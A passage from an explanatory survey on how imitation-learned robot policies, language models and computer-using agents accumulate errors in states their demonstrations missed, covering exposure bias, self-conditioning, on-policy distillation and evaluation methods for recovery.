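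On a real robot, history helped most clearly when the robot executed few actions between observations. In a task that required shaking a single pill out of a bottle, the robot executed two actions at a time and succeeded in 50% of attempts with two frames of history and 90% with eight. Its best result with two frames was 75%, when it executed eight actions at a time. For sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, the best results were 80% with two frames and 85% with eight. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. Performance fell again with 12 frames, probably because longer histories require more data. In one simulated pushing task, longer histories hurt performance overall, and Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion was the cause.

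### How far the explanations conflict

The Tool Hang result is hard to reconcile with this account, because Zeng and colleagues themselves describe the expert in that experiment as deterministic and memoryless. One of the two explanations they offer is that the training set was small, which made compounding error unusually important. Zhang and colleagues used 100 demonstrations in one test and 50 in another. Zeng and colleagues' own results fit this explanation well. With 100 demonstrations, chunks of four actions worked best even for their memoryless expert, but this advantage disappeared with more data.

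They also suggest that keeping only the expert's successes, about 70% of its attempts, made the remaining demonstrations depend on the past. This is less convincing, because if an expert always takes the same action in the same state, discarding its failures changes which states appear in the data but not the action recorded in each. Discarding failures could still have removed useful recoveries, but that would be a gap in coverage rather than an effect of memory.

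Lazzati and colleagues have evidence against memory as the main reason chunking helps. They estimated the importance of memory on each Libero-90 task by how much better an old observation predicted the demonstrator's action than the current one did. This estimate had little relation to how much chunking helped. But it averages over the whole demonstration, so a brief pause can decide the outcome while barely changing the estimate. In their drawer example, the policy given the current observation predicted actions about as well as the one given a delayed observation, except around a short pause near step 80, where its rollouts then went wrong.

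The amount of data probably explains another disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues say that policies with long histories usually perform very poorly, but they trained on 50 demonstrations per task. Nearly all the successful long-history policies in the other study were trained on at least 200. Chunking or random delays are therefore safer when there is little data and the system is stable without feedback. With several hundred demonstrations, a longer history may give the same steadiness and let the robot react to surprises.

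### When there is no information about the right action

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the curb, and none of the recordings includes a pedestrian. Adding noise to the steering during recording would have captured the driver correcting the car's position, but not yielding to anyone. Training for stability draws the car back toward the middle of the lane, which may be where the pedestrian is standing. Adversarial imitation in a simulator with an empty road would not teach the policy to stop for a pedestrian, and a chunked policy may not use a new observation for another second.

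A network might still brake because the pedestrian resembles an obstacle it has seen, but that depends on how it happens to generalize. Two experts could have produced the same recordings and behaved identically in the simulator while responding differently to the pedestrian. Without further information or assumptions, no training method can determine which expert to imitate.

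## Do language models drift in the same way?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that gives a probability to every possible next token. The next state is the text with the new token added at the end. The horizon T is the number of tokens in the answer. If the model can also run commands or search the web, the state includes the results.

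Language models first learn from text that people wrote. At each position in a document, the model receives the real text up to that point and predicts the next token. Training scores each prediction with the logarithmic penalty. This is behavior cloning with human writers as the experts, also known as *teacher forcing*. When the model later writes an answer, it predicts each new token partly from its own earlier text, which may contain mistakes unlike any in the training documents. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias* because training has exposed the model only to text from other sources.

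Tokens come from a finite list, so a model can match a writer exactly, without the difficulties of continuous actions. But a wrong token normally stays in the text, and the model can only compensate for it in what it writes later, whereas a car that has drifted can return to the middle of the lane and be in the same state as before.

### Mixing in the model's own words

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed an early remedy and tested it on networks that caption photographs. Before each prediction in training, the network received at random either the true previous word or one it had chosen itself. It received mostly true words at first and mostly its own words later. The captions' BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with captions written by people, rose from 28.8 to 30.6. When the network received only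 its own words from the start, the score was 11.2. Replacing some true words with random ones gave 29.2, so random noise alone accounted for a small part of the gain.

Scheduled sampling moves training toward the learner's states but keeps the targets recorded for the expert's states, a flaw that DAgger avoids. Suppose the recorded caption is "two dogs play on a beach", and the network receives its own word "on" in place of "play". The target is still the next recorded word, so the network learns to write "two dogs on on". An expert asked to continue from "two dogs on", as in DAgger, would have written "a".

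In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked whether exposure bias does much harm. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either real text or text it had written itself. If errors accumulated, real text should have helped more as the passages got longer. Real passages of 20 to 60 tokens improved automatic quality scores by about 1% at most compared with model-written ones, and the gap did not grow with length. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave an average of 3.61 to continuations of 60 real tokens and 3.59 to continuations of 60 model-written ones. Even after a passage of shuffled words, the quality of the model's writing gradually recovered.

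These tests measured mainly how well the text read. A made-up biography can include an invented battle in its second sentence and still read well in its tenth. The recovery cost u is small if only clumsy prose counts as an error, but much higher if every later sentence has to be true. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture overall quality, since a program that ignored all previous words would pass easily.

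Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded the opposite, that exposure bias makes errors accumulate and lowers the quality of the generated text. They also argue that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, fails to capture this. Perplexity is calculated with the correct text before every token, so, like error on held-out demonstrations, it doesn't measure how well the model does after its own mistakes.

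### The 37% argument

A popular argument says that long answers are bound to fail. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that all n tokens are right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

At an error rate of 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. People usually associate the argument with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who gave a talk in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.)

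Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened at the other steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. They also show that the same formula supports a more optimistic conclusion, that an improvement which looks negligible on a test of single steps can make much longer tasks possible. The number of steps a model can complete without error half the time is $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 693 at 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%.

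The independence assumption matters because errors may cluster. Suppose a model gets 10% of the tokens wrong on one question in ten and makes no errors on the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of its 100-token answers contain no errors. Foster and colleagues relied on the same distinction when they counted spoiled episodes instead of wrong decisions.

In practice, errors depend on one another. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing whether a model's earlier answers in a long text were right or wrong changed its later accuracy. Accuracy also fell with length when the share of correct earlier answers stayed the same, so the formula overestimates the chance that a long answer is flawless. The effect of earlier errors does not change that chance, because it begins only after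 the first mistake, but it can make recovery harder.

Models can also repair their mistakes, contrary to the assumption that they never do. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model explicitly corrected the error in 26.9% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3%, and gave a wrong answer in 27.8%. A simpler, rule-based classification of the results put the last figure at 43.0%.

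Suppose a model's own errors also ruin the answer 27.8% of the time. At one error per 100 tokens, the chance of a correct 100-token answer is then 76% instead of 37%, but the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer is still only 6%. Repairs slow the decline, but the success rate still falls exponentially unless unrepaired errors are very rare. Inserted errors may also be easier to repair than the model's own.

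### When the history contains mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. The models were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect in the first turn. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but even the largest Qwen3, which did best, had made one in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

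A running sum has the same weakness as the marching program, since one wrong sum makes every later sum wrong even if the later additions are correct. The researchers therefore also graded each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. This accuracy also fell during a run. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

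Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than in the first turn, so length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

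The researchers suggest that this happens because a language model is trained mostly to predict the most likely continuation. A page of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum, so a model that predicts text well may produce one. The car drifts for a different reason, which is that the recordings don't show what to do at the edge of the lane. A language model can go wrong even in a state that resembles its training data, if mistakes in that data were followed by more mistakes.

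Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, and self-conditioning disappeared when they did. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. However, the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and these models had been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. Deleting old turns also helped a model that did not write out its reasoning, while telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results.

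Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up within one turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, GPT-5 left at most about one error uncorrected per 10,000 additions, although it had to write a long text to reach that accuracy.

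How quickly a model fails also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a follow-up on the same sizes of Qwen3, in which the model only had to write down a counter and add one to it at each step. The counter stayed reliable at lengths where the running sum failed, although inserting other blocks of text disrupted it.

### Mistakes in earlier attempts

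Written reasoning does not protect a model from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions, most of them written by other models, and told them to check these drafts before solving the problem. The table shows how often some of the models were right on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

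| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models' scores dropped little, and on some other problem sets they didn't drop at all. Most other models' scores dropped sharply, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that the models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong drafts than answers written without a draft were.

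This seems to conflict with the finding that written reasoning removes self-conditioning, and Qwen3 appears in both studies. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. In the running sum, a model needs only the last total and can ignore how it was reached. In the other study, the model must read a failed attempt at the same problem it has to solve, which is harder to ignore. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from round to round when it repeatedly revised its own answers, but improved steadily with a majority vote over independent attempts, so for such a model starting over is safer than revising.

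### Practicing on artificial mistakes

Pomerleau trained a car to recover by shifting the camera image and calculating the right steering angle. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried the equivalent for text in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025). They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the training loss so that the models would learn to react to mistakes without learning to make them.

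The models became good at spotting artificial mistakes, but they were much worse at spotting mistakes made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the version based on Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the artificial mistakes and 8% of the copy's. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. The accuracy of the final answers rose by roughly ten percentage points for two of the models on Sudoku, and otherwise by little or nothing.

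The artificial mistakes were realistic. For multiplication, the researchers generated 10,000 of them for each place where a model had gone wrong, and in at least 95% of cases these included the model's exact error. Wu and colleagues conclude that the remaining difference is the context in which an error occurs. If a network miscalculates a sum, the same weakness may keep it from detecting the error, whereas an error inserted at a random place usually falls on a sum the network can do. The view from a car a meter from the middle of the lane is much the same however the car got there, which may be why shifted images worked better for driving.

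### Learning from a teacher's scores

*On-policy distillation* trains a model on mistakes it really makes. The learner, or student, is usually a smaller model, and a stronger model serves as the teacher. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. At each position in that answer, the teacher calculates the probabilities it would give to the next token after the student's text so far.
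3. An update makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's at those positions.
4. The updated student writes new answers.

If $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t, a common penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)} .$$

Calculating this for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version scores only the token $y_t$ that the student wrote, using $\log q_t(y_t)-\log p_t(y_t)$. Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". If the student gave "54" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −4.1, and the update makes "54" less likely. A token with a probability of 60% under the student and 90% under the teacher scores +0.4.

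The procedure resembles DAgger, with a program in place of the human expert. The teacher only processes the student's finished answer and doesn't have to write one, so labeling thousands of states is far easier than it was for the pilot with the joystick. However, the student must keep writing new answers throughout training, while a fixed set of the teacher's answers can be reused many times.

Most versions score each token separately. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this myopic. Suppose the student starts a proof by a method that the teacher could complete but the student cannot. The first step gets a good score, although it leads to states where the student will fail. A version that works on whole answers also counts the later low scores against the first step, which makes it a form of reinforcement learning with the teacher's scores as rewards.

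### How much on-policy distillation gains

Many researchers have found that on-policy distillation can do much better than cloning the teacher's answers. One explanation is that the student is misspecified, for example because it is too small to imitate a large teacher fully. Sriraman and colleagues object that on-policy distillation also does better when the two models have the same architecture and the teacher has simply been trained further. They propose that the advantage in such cases comes from the teacher's own errors, and their noisy-expert theorem describes this situation.

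In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed only whether the student or the teacher generated the training answers, and found almost no difference in the best results. Their main student models had 1 billion parameters and learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from teachers with 8 billion. The best average accuracy was 72% for students trained on their own answers and 73% for students trained on the teacher's.

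The choice of penalty mattered more. The forward version of the divergence averages over the teacher's probabilities and penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. It gave 71–73% accuracy in every setting. The reverse version, shown above, penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Its accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%. In a more detailed test on the arithmetic task at a low learning rate, it worked much better when the student wrote the answers.

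Training on the student's own answers did help with arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training, where accuracy was 10–15% higher with either penalty. In a further experiment on mathematics problems, the best student had trained on its own answers with the reverse penalty, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once. The teacher's answers in that experiment averaged 622 tokens, compared with 94–135 in the main tests, so the result fits the idea that drift matters mainly in long answers. The largest student had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to larger models or to answers of many thousands of tokens.

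The same study also shows that a teacher's guidance can depend strongly on the student's current state. The researchers instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on the teacher's answers switched to Spanish almost completely, as did students trained on their own answers with the forward penalty. With the reverse penalty, students trained on their own answers mostly continued in English. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that when an answer began in English, the teacher also assigned a high probability to an English continuation, so the student received little training signal to switch. That is useful if we don't want the student to pick up the teacher's style, but a teacher can also follow a bad beginning instead of showing how it would have started the answer.

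Developers usually apply on-policy distillation late in training. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it at an earlier stage. The student continues passages from ordinary training documents for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the continuations.

### Agents that copy an expert's commands

An *agent* here is a language model that works on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results. Developers often train one on recordings of a stronger model doing such tasks. When the agent works alone, its own actions lead to states such as a half-edited file, a missing program or a search that keeps returning the wrong pages. Its mistakes can change the computer as well as the text. If it deletes a file that has no backup, no later command can restore it.

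Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until they failed the task. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates are rough because judging whether a step was correct is partly subjective.

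On the other hand, a computer often reports errors. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information, and may make it worse. An error message provides such information. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error by themselves also recovered from 56.8% of their later errors. The figure was 76.0% for later errors of the same type and 47.5% for those of a different type. The agents could still fail the task because of errors they had not fixed.

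Recordings of an expert can include recoveries, because experts also issue commands that fail. Recoveries often come late in a recording, so truncating it may remove them. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained agents with 8 billion parameters on the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of the same recordings. They then gave each agent eight attempts at each of a set of terminal tasks, and sorted the successes by whether the agent had encountered a particular failure before succeeding.

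| Tokens kept from each recording | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Agent avoided the failure | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Agent recovered from the failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues take the last row as a sign that longer recordings support recovery. The number of recoveries rose, but successes without the failure rose by a larger proportion, so recoveries fell from 78% of successes with the shortest recordings to 75% with the longest. Without knowing how often each agent ran into the failure, we can't tell whether the agents became better at recovering or just better at the tasks.

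Using more of each recording eventually stopped helping. The agents trained on 16,000 tokens solved 26 different tasks, compared with 29 for those trained on 12,000, and their successful runs averaged 12.7 steps instead of 10.8. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to continue when they no longer needed to.

Choosing the late parts more carefully worked better. Dang and colleagues trained an agent on the beginnings of the recordings, then trained it further on only the later parts to which it already gave a high probability. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, possibly because these parts are closest to what the agent would do itself, and so to the states it will reach. But all the training data still came from the teacher, whose failed commands are not necessarily the ones the student will issue. The multiplication and Sudoku experiments suggest that learning to correct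 one kind of mistake may not carry over to the other.

### Rewarding the model's own attempts

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts, without an expert's answer at each step. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program checks the results, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or by running tests on code. Training then makes the tokens in successful solutions more likely and those in failed ones less likely.

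Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54", corrects the error two lines later and reaches the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the whole solution earns a reward, including the correction. The model is therefore trained to recover from its own mistakes in the contexts where it makes them, even if no person or teacher model demonstrated such a recovery. Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why reinforcement learning has produced self-correction while their artificial mistakes did not. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers had already proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015.

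Reinforcement learning has since become the dominant way to train models for reasoning, so the usual account of exposure bias describes only the imitation stage of their training. Part of the later training takes place in states the model itself has produced, and rewards depend on the final result instead of agreement with a writer. An unusual token is therefore not penalized if the answer is right. This further weakens the 37% argument, which counts every wrong token as a failure.

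It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from training on the model's own states. Piskorz and colleagues point out that comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning usually change several things at once, including the penalty, the source of feedback and the learning rate. When they gave their distilled students further reinforcement learning on harder arithmetic puzzles, the students that ended up best had trained on the teacher's answers, though they solved almost none of these puzzles at the start. The early advantage of students trained on their own answers did not reliably last.

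Reinforcement learning also needs some attempts to succeed. If every attempt at a problem fails, a reward for correct answers doesn't show which one was closest, whereas a teacher could still score each token. And the attempts cover only the tasks, tools and lengths used in training. An agent trained on jobs of fifty commands will encounter new states in a job of five hundred, with a much longer record of its own decisions in its context.

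## How can an evaluation find the states that the demonstrations missed?

Recordings of fifty-command jobs can't show what an agent does after its four-hundredth command. To find out, we have to let the learner act and examine the states it reaches. A *coverage hole* is a set of states that the learner reaches but the demonstrations contain rarely or never. We can look for such holes in six steps:

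1. Record the states the learner visits in ordinary rollouts.
2. Compare its error rate on these states with its error rate on the expert's states.
3. Divide the states into groups, and compare how often the learner errs in each group and how often each policy visits it.
4. Start the learner in rare states, or push it into them, and measure how often it recovers.
5. Lengthen the episodes and check whether the chance of a first failure per step rises.
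6. Run the expert from the same starts.

### Two error rates

The record of a rollout should contain everything the policy received, including its own previous actions if it uses them. In a simulator, the starting state and every action are also worth saving, so that we can recreate any moment later.

The second step gives the measure that Spencer and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, but it requires the expert's answers in the learner's states. A planning program can supply thousands of these answers. People are less reliable, as Laskey and colleagues found when students tried to reproduce their own demonstrations. We can estimate this inconsistency by mixing some of the original demonstration states into the batch the person labels. If the person contradicts the original action in 10% of those, an error rate of 12% on the learner's states is weak evidence of a gap in the demonstrations.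 Where several actions would be equally good, the outcome of the rollout is a better guide than agreement with the expert.

Once engineers know of a particular gap in the demonstrations, they may be able to test for it without rollouts. Cowling, whose robot arms often failed to leave their resting position, suggests giving each policy the opening images of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second. Cowling has not yet tested whether this check predicts how often the arm starts moving.

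### Errors by group

In a hypothetical example, a robot that puts mugs on a shelf often knocks one over, but the person who demonstrated the task rarely did.

| | Share of the expert's states | Share of the learner's states | Learner's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on its side | 0.5% | 20% | 60% |
| Mug upright | 99.5% | 80% | 0.5% |

The average error rate is 0.8% on the expert's states and 12.4% on the learner's:

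$$0.005\times0.60+0.995\times0.005\approx0.008,\qquad 0.20\times0.60+0.80\times0.005=0.124 .$$

The density ratio for mugs on their sides is 20/0.5 = 40. Neither average shows where the errors are, but the table does.

Dividing the held-out demonstrations into the same groups would have given an early warning. Out of 10,000 held-out frames, 50 would show a mug on its side, and the learner would be wrong on 30 of those but on only about 50 of the other 9,950. However, the 50 frames of a fallen mug might all come from one accident, and only rollouts can show that the learner spends a fifth of its time in such states. If the person had never knocked a mug over, the held-out demonstrations would have given no warning.

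In the example, the learner's error rate within each group is the same on both policies' states. That need not be true. For each group g, let $p_g$ and $q_g$ be the shares of the expert's and the learner's states, and let $e_g$ and $f_g$ be the learner's error rates on those two sets. The difference between the two averages is then

$$\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,e_g+\sum_g q_g\,(f_g-e_g).$$

The first sum comes from the learner spending more time in difficult groups than the expert did, and the second from the learner meeting harder states within a group. If the learner's error rate with upright mugs were 3% on its own states instead of 0.5%, the second sum would be two percentage points. That would suggest another gap in the demonstrations with upright mugs, perhaps when the mugs are near the edge of the table.

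A poor choice of groups can hide states that the demonstrations missed. Suppose we had grouped the states by location and put the mugs on their sides in a "near the shelf" group, along with upright mugs that make up 9.5% of the expert's states. The group's error rate on the demonstrations would be only 3.5%, and its density ratio about 2.8. Very small groups, on the other hand, give noisy estimates. If the demonstrations contain only two frames from a group, one more frame would reduce the estimated density ratio by a third.

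*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of simulated robot arms by the stage of the task and by what had gone wrong. The policy LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of attempts when the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 22% when it was badly positioned while placing one. Fast-WAM, another policy, recovered in 65% of attempts when the arm was badly positioned while placing an object.

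LingBot-VA had the highest recovery rate over all 200 scenarios, but Fast-WAM led when each of the nine groups counted equally. One group contained only two scenarios, so each made up 5.6% of the equally weighted average, compared with 0.5% of the ordinary one. The group labels also depended partly on the annotators' judgment. The annotators agreed on the stage in about 92% of cases and on the type of error in about 83%, and a majority vote settled the disagreements.

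### Starting the learner in trouble

A learner can need many rollouts to reach a rare state by itself, so engineers often start it in that state. Li and colleagues had annotators mark the point in each failed rollout after which the policy did not recover. They reset the simulator, replayed the actions up to that point and let a policy take over. They rejected a scenario if the replay left the gripper or an object two millimeters or more from its position in the original rollout.

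Part of the test used LIBERO, the collection of simulated tasks that includes Libero-90. From the normal starting positions, a policy called UnifoLM succeeded in 98.8% of attempts and π0.5 in 94.2%. From the failure states, UnifoLM succeeded in 48.0% and π0.5 in 64.4%, so anyone choosing between them by ordinary success rate would have picked the policy that was worse at recovering.

The size of the drop depends on how Li and colleagues selected the scenarios. They kept those in which four reference policies together succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. This filter removes failures that are easy to recover from, so recovery rates on the rest don't measure how often a policy would recover from an ordinary mistake. It also removes states from which none of the reference policies recovered, which may include the most serious gaps in the demonstrations.

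*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 failures from policies acting in LIBERO and sorted them by what recovery requires. An AI model located each failure in the video and classified it, so some labels may be wrong. On one set of tasks, π0 recovered in 56.4% of cases when it only had to try the same action again, 41.9% when it had to adapt its action to a slightly changed scene, 24.6% when it first had to put the object back into a usable position, and 8.4% when something else now blocked the task.

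In the recovery test, Liu and colleagues also found that recovery became less frequent as they increased the length of each action chunk from 4 to 32 actions. Engineers could easily overlook this if they choose the chunk length by success rate from normal starts, where longer chunks often help.

Another method is to start the episode normally and disturb it once. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) moves the gripper or an object sideways by a limited amount at a random moment, and uses the same disturbance for every policy it compares. The disturbances should resemble the deviations that policies produce on their own, so *CARE* (2026) first runs the policies, estimates which deviations occur at each stage of the task, and draws the test disturbances from that distribution. Such a test concentrates on states that policies actually reach, but it can't reveal a type of failure that was absent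 from the first runs. *EgoRecovery* (2026) has a similar limit, because its tests start from new examples of the same kinds of failure that it used for training.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes a test that starts the car at various distances and angles from the lane's center line. The car passes if, within five seconds and without a collision, it comes within half a meter and five degrees of that line and stays there for one second. Plotting the share of passes against the starting offset would show at which offsets the car often fails to recover. The training drives began at most 0.25 meters and three degrees off center, so larger offsets would test how well the policy generalizes. The paper reports an informal observation, made outside this test, that the car returned to its lane after leaving it.

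Tests that restart a policy in the middle of a failure can miss failures that depend on its memory. *FailPoint-X* (2026) restores the exact simulator state but clears the policy's stored observations and planned actions, which gives all policies the same start. However, a policy that keeps braking because its recent inputs show it braking might drive off normally after such a reset. To reproduce that failure, the test would also have to restore the policy's history.

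The same method works for language models that operate a computer. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) takes a run in which an agent went wrong, rebuilds the resulting state of the computer, and gives the agent a limited number of steps to return to a specified earlier goal. It tests each agent on its own errors, because another agent's errors might lead to states that the tested agent never reaches.

### Longer episodes

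A learner usually completes fewer episodes as they get longer, even if its errors do not compound, because a constant chance of failure per step also adds up. To detect a change over time, we need the failure rate among the episodes that are still going well:

$$h_t=\frac{\text{episodes that first fail at step }t}{\text{episodes with no failure before step }t}.$$

If $h_t$ is 0.1% in the first hundred steps and 0.5% in the last hundred, some problem is building up before it causes a visible failure. The car may be drifting within its lane, or an agent's command history may be getting too long to use well.

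To test whether errors compound, an evaluation should repeat the same task throughout the episode, for example by having the robot put away identical mugs one after another. Otherwise the later steps may be harder. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the ABot-M0 policy succeeded in 92.0% of attempts on LIBERO's long tasks and in 97.4% to 100% on the three other task sets. The long tasks involve different actions as well as more of them, so this comparison doesn't show that errors compounded.

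A mixture of easy and hard episodes can hide a rise in the failure rate. Suppose half of the episodes have a failure rate of 1% per step and the other half 0.1%. At the start, the average is 0.55%. After 300 steps, most of the hard episodes have ended, and the average among the remaining episodes is 0.16%, although the rate has not changed within any episode. Comparing only episodes that begin under similar conditions reduces this effect.

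*FailPoint-X* gives policies up to 1,800 steps to recover and also reports results for limits of 600 and 1,200 steps. Under a short limit, slow recoveries count as failures.

### The expert from the same starts

If the expert succeeds from a start where the learner fails, a recovery exists that the learner has not learned. If both fail, the mistake may be impossible to undo, or the environment may have changed so much that the old way of doing the task no longer works. Recording the expert again from an ordinary start can show whether the environment has shifted.

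Other policies can partly replace the expert. In one set of tests by Li and colleagues, policies recovered only 15% to 20% of the time from states their own failures had produced, while the best other policy for each group recovered 58% to 70% of the time, so the states were recoverable. Each scenario was chosen because the policy that produced it had failed there, so the gap may overstate how much worse policies are at fixing their own mistakes.

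Human recoveries are stronger evidence that a failure can be undone. Four people working with Liu and colleagues recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failures, but the researchers used these for training and kept the scenarios out of the final test. The recordings therefore show that people can undo failures of this kind, but not that every test scenario is recoverable. On the largest group of tasks, none of the six policies ever recovered when an object blocked the way. Without an expert's result from the same states, we can't tell how much of this is due to the policies and how much to the difficulty of the states.

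Restoring the original conditions can also help. Cowling suspected that dim light had contributed to the robot arms' failure to start. The same Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. SmolVLA started in 36 of 50 in brighter light and 32 of 50 in dim light. The lighting therefore explains part of the problem for Diffusion Policy, but its arm still failed to start in 34 of the 50 brighter rollouts.

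### How many rollouts are enough?

Suppose each of the learner's rollouts has a 1% chance of entering a region of states that the demonstrations missed. LIBERO's usual protocol has 50 rollouts per task, and the chance that 50 independent rollouts all miss the region is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. It takes 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of entering the region at least once.

If none of n independent rollouts fails, the failure rate may still be above zero. A failure rate of p would produce such a clean record with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

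$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Fifty clean rollouts therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 6%, and 300 for about 1%.

Both calculations require independent rollouts. Running a deterministic policy ten times from the same simulated start may give the same result ten times. In *RoboRecover*, 17 pairs of test scenarios each came from a single original rollout, so Li and colleagues treated each pair as one unit when they estimated the uncertainty of their results.

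Evaluations on real robots often have too few rollouts even to compare policies. Cowling puts the uncertainty of a success rate from ten rollouts at about 15 percentage points in either direction, which is roughly one standard error. At 95% confidence, five successes in ten rollouts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

With forced starts, we need roughly 100 attempts to estimate the learner's recovery rate from the hole to within about ten percentage points. If we waited for the learner to enter the hole by itself, getting 100 attempts would take about 10,000 rollouts. But the overall risk also depends on how often the learner enters the hole, which we can measure only with ordinary rollouts. If it entered in 3 of 300 rollouts, the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. With a 60% chance of failure inside the hole, the overall failure rate would be between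 about 0.1% and 1.7%.

Comparing two policies on identical tasks also saves rollouts, because the tasks on which only one succeeds show which is better. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested policies on 1,506 shared tasks with one rollout each. With changed camera positions, one new policy succeeded on 71 tasks where its baseline failed, and failed on 9 where the baseline succeeded. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. For a second pair of policies, the numbers were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

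### Changing the scene on purpose

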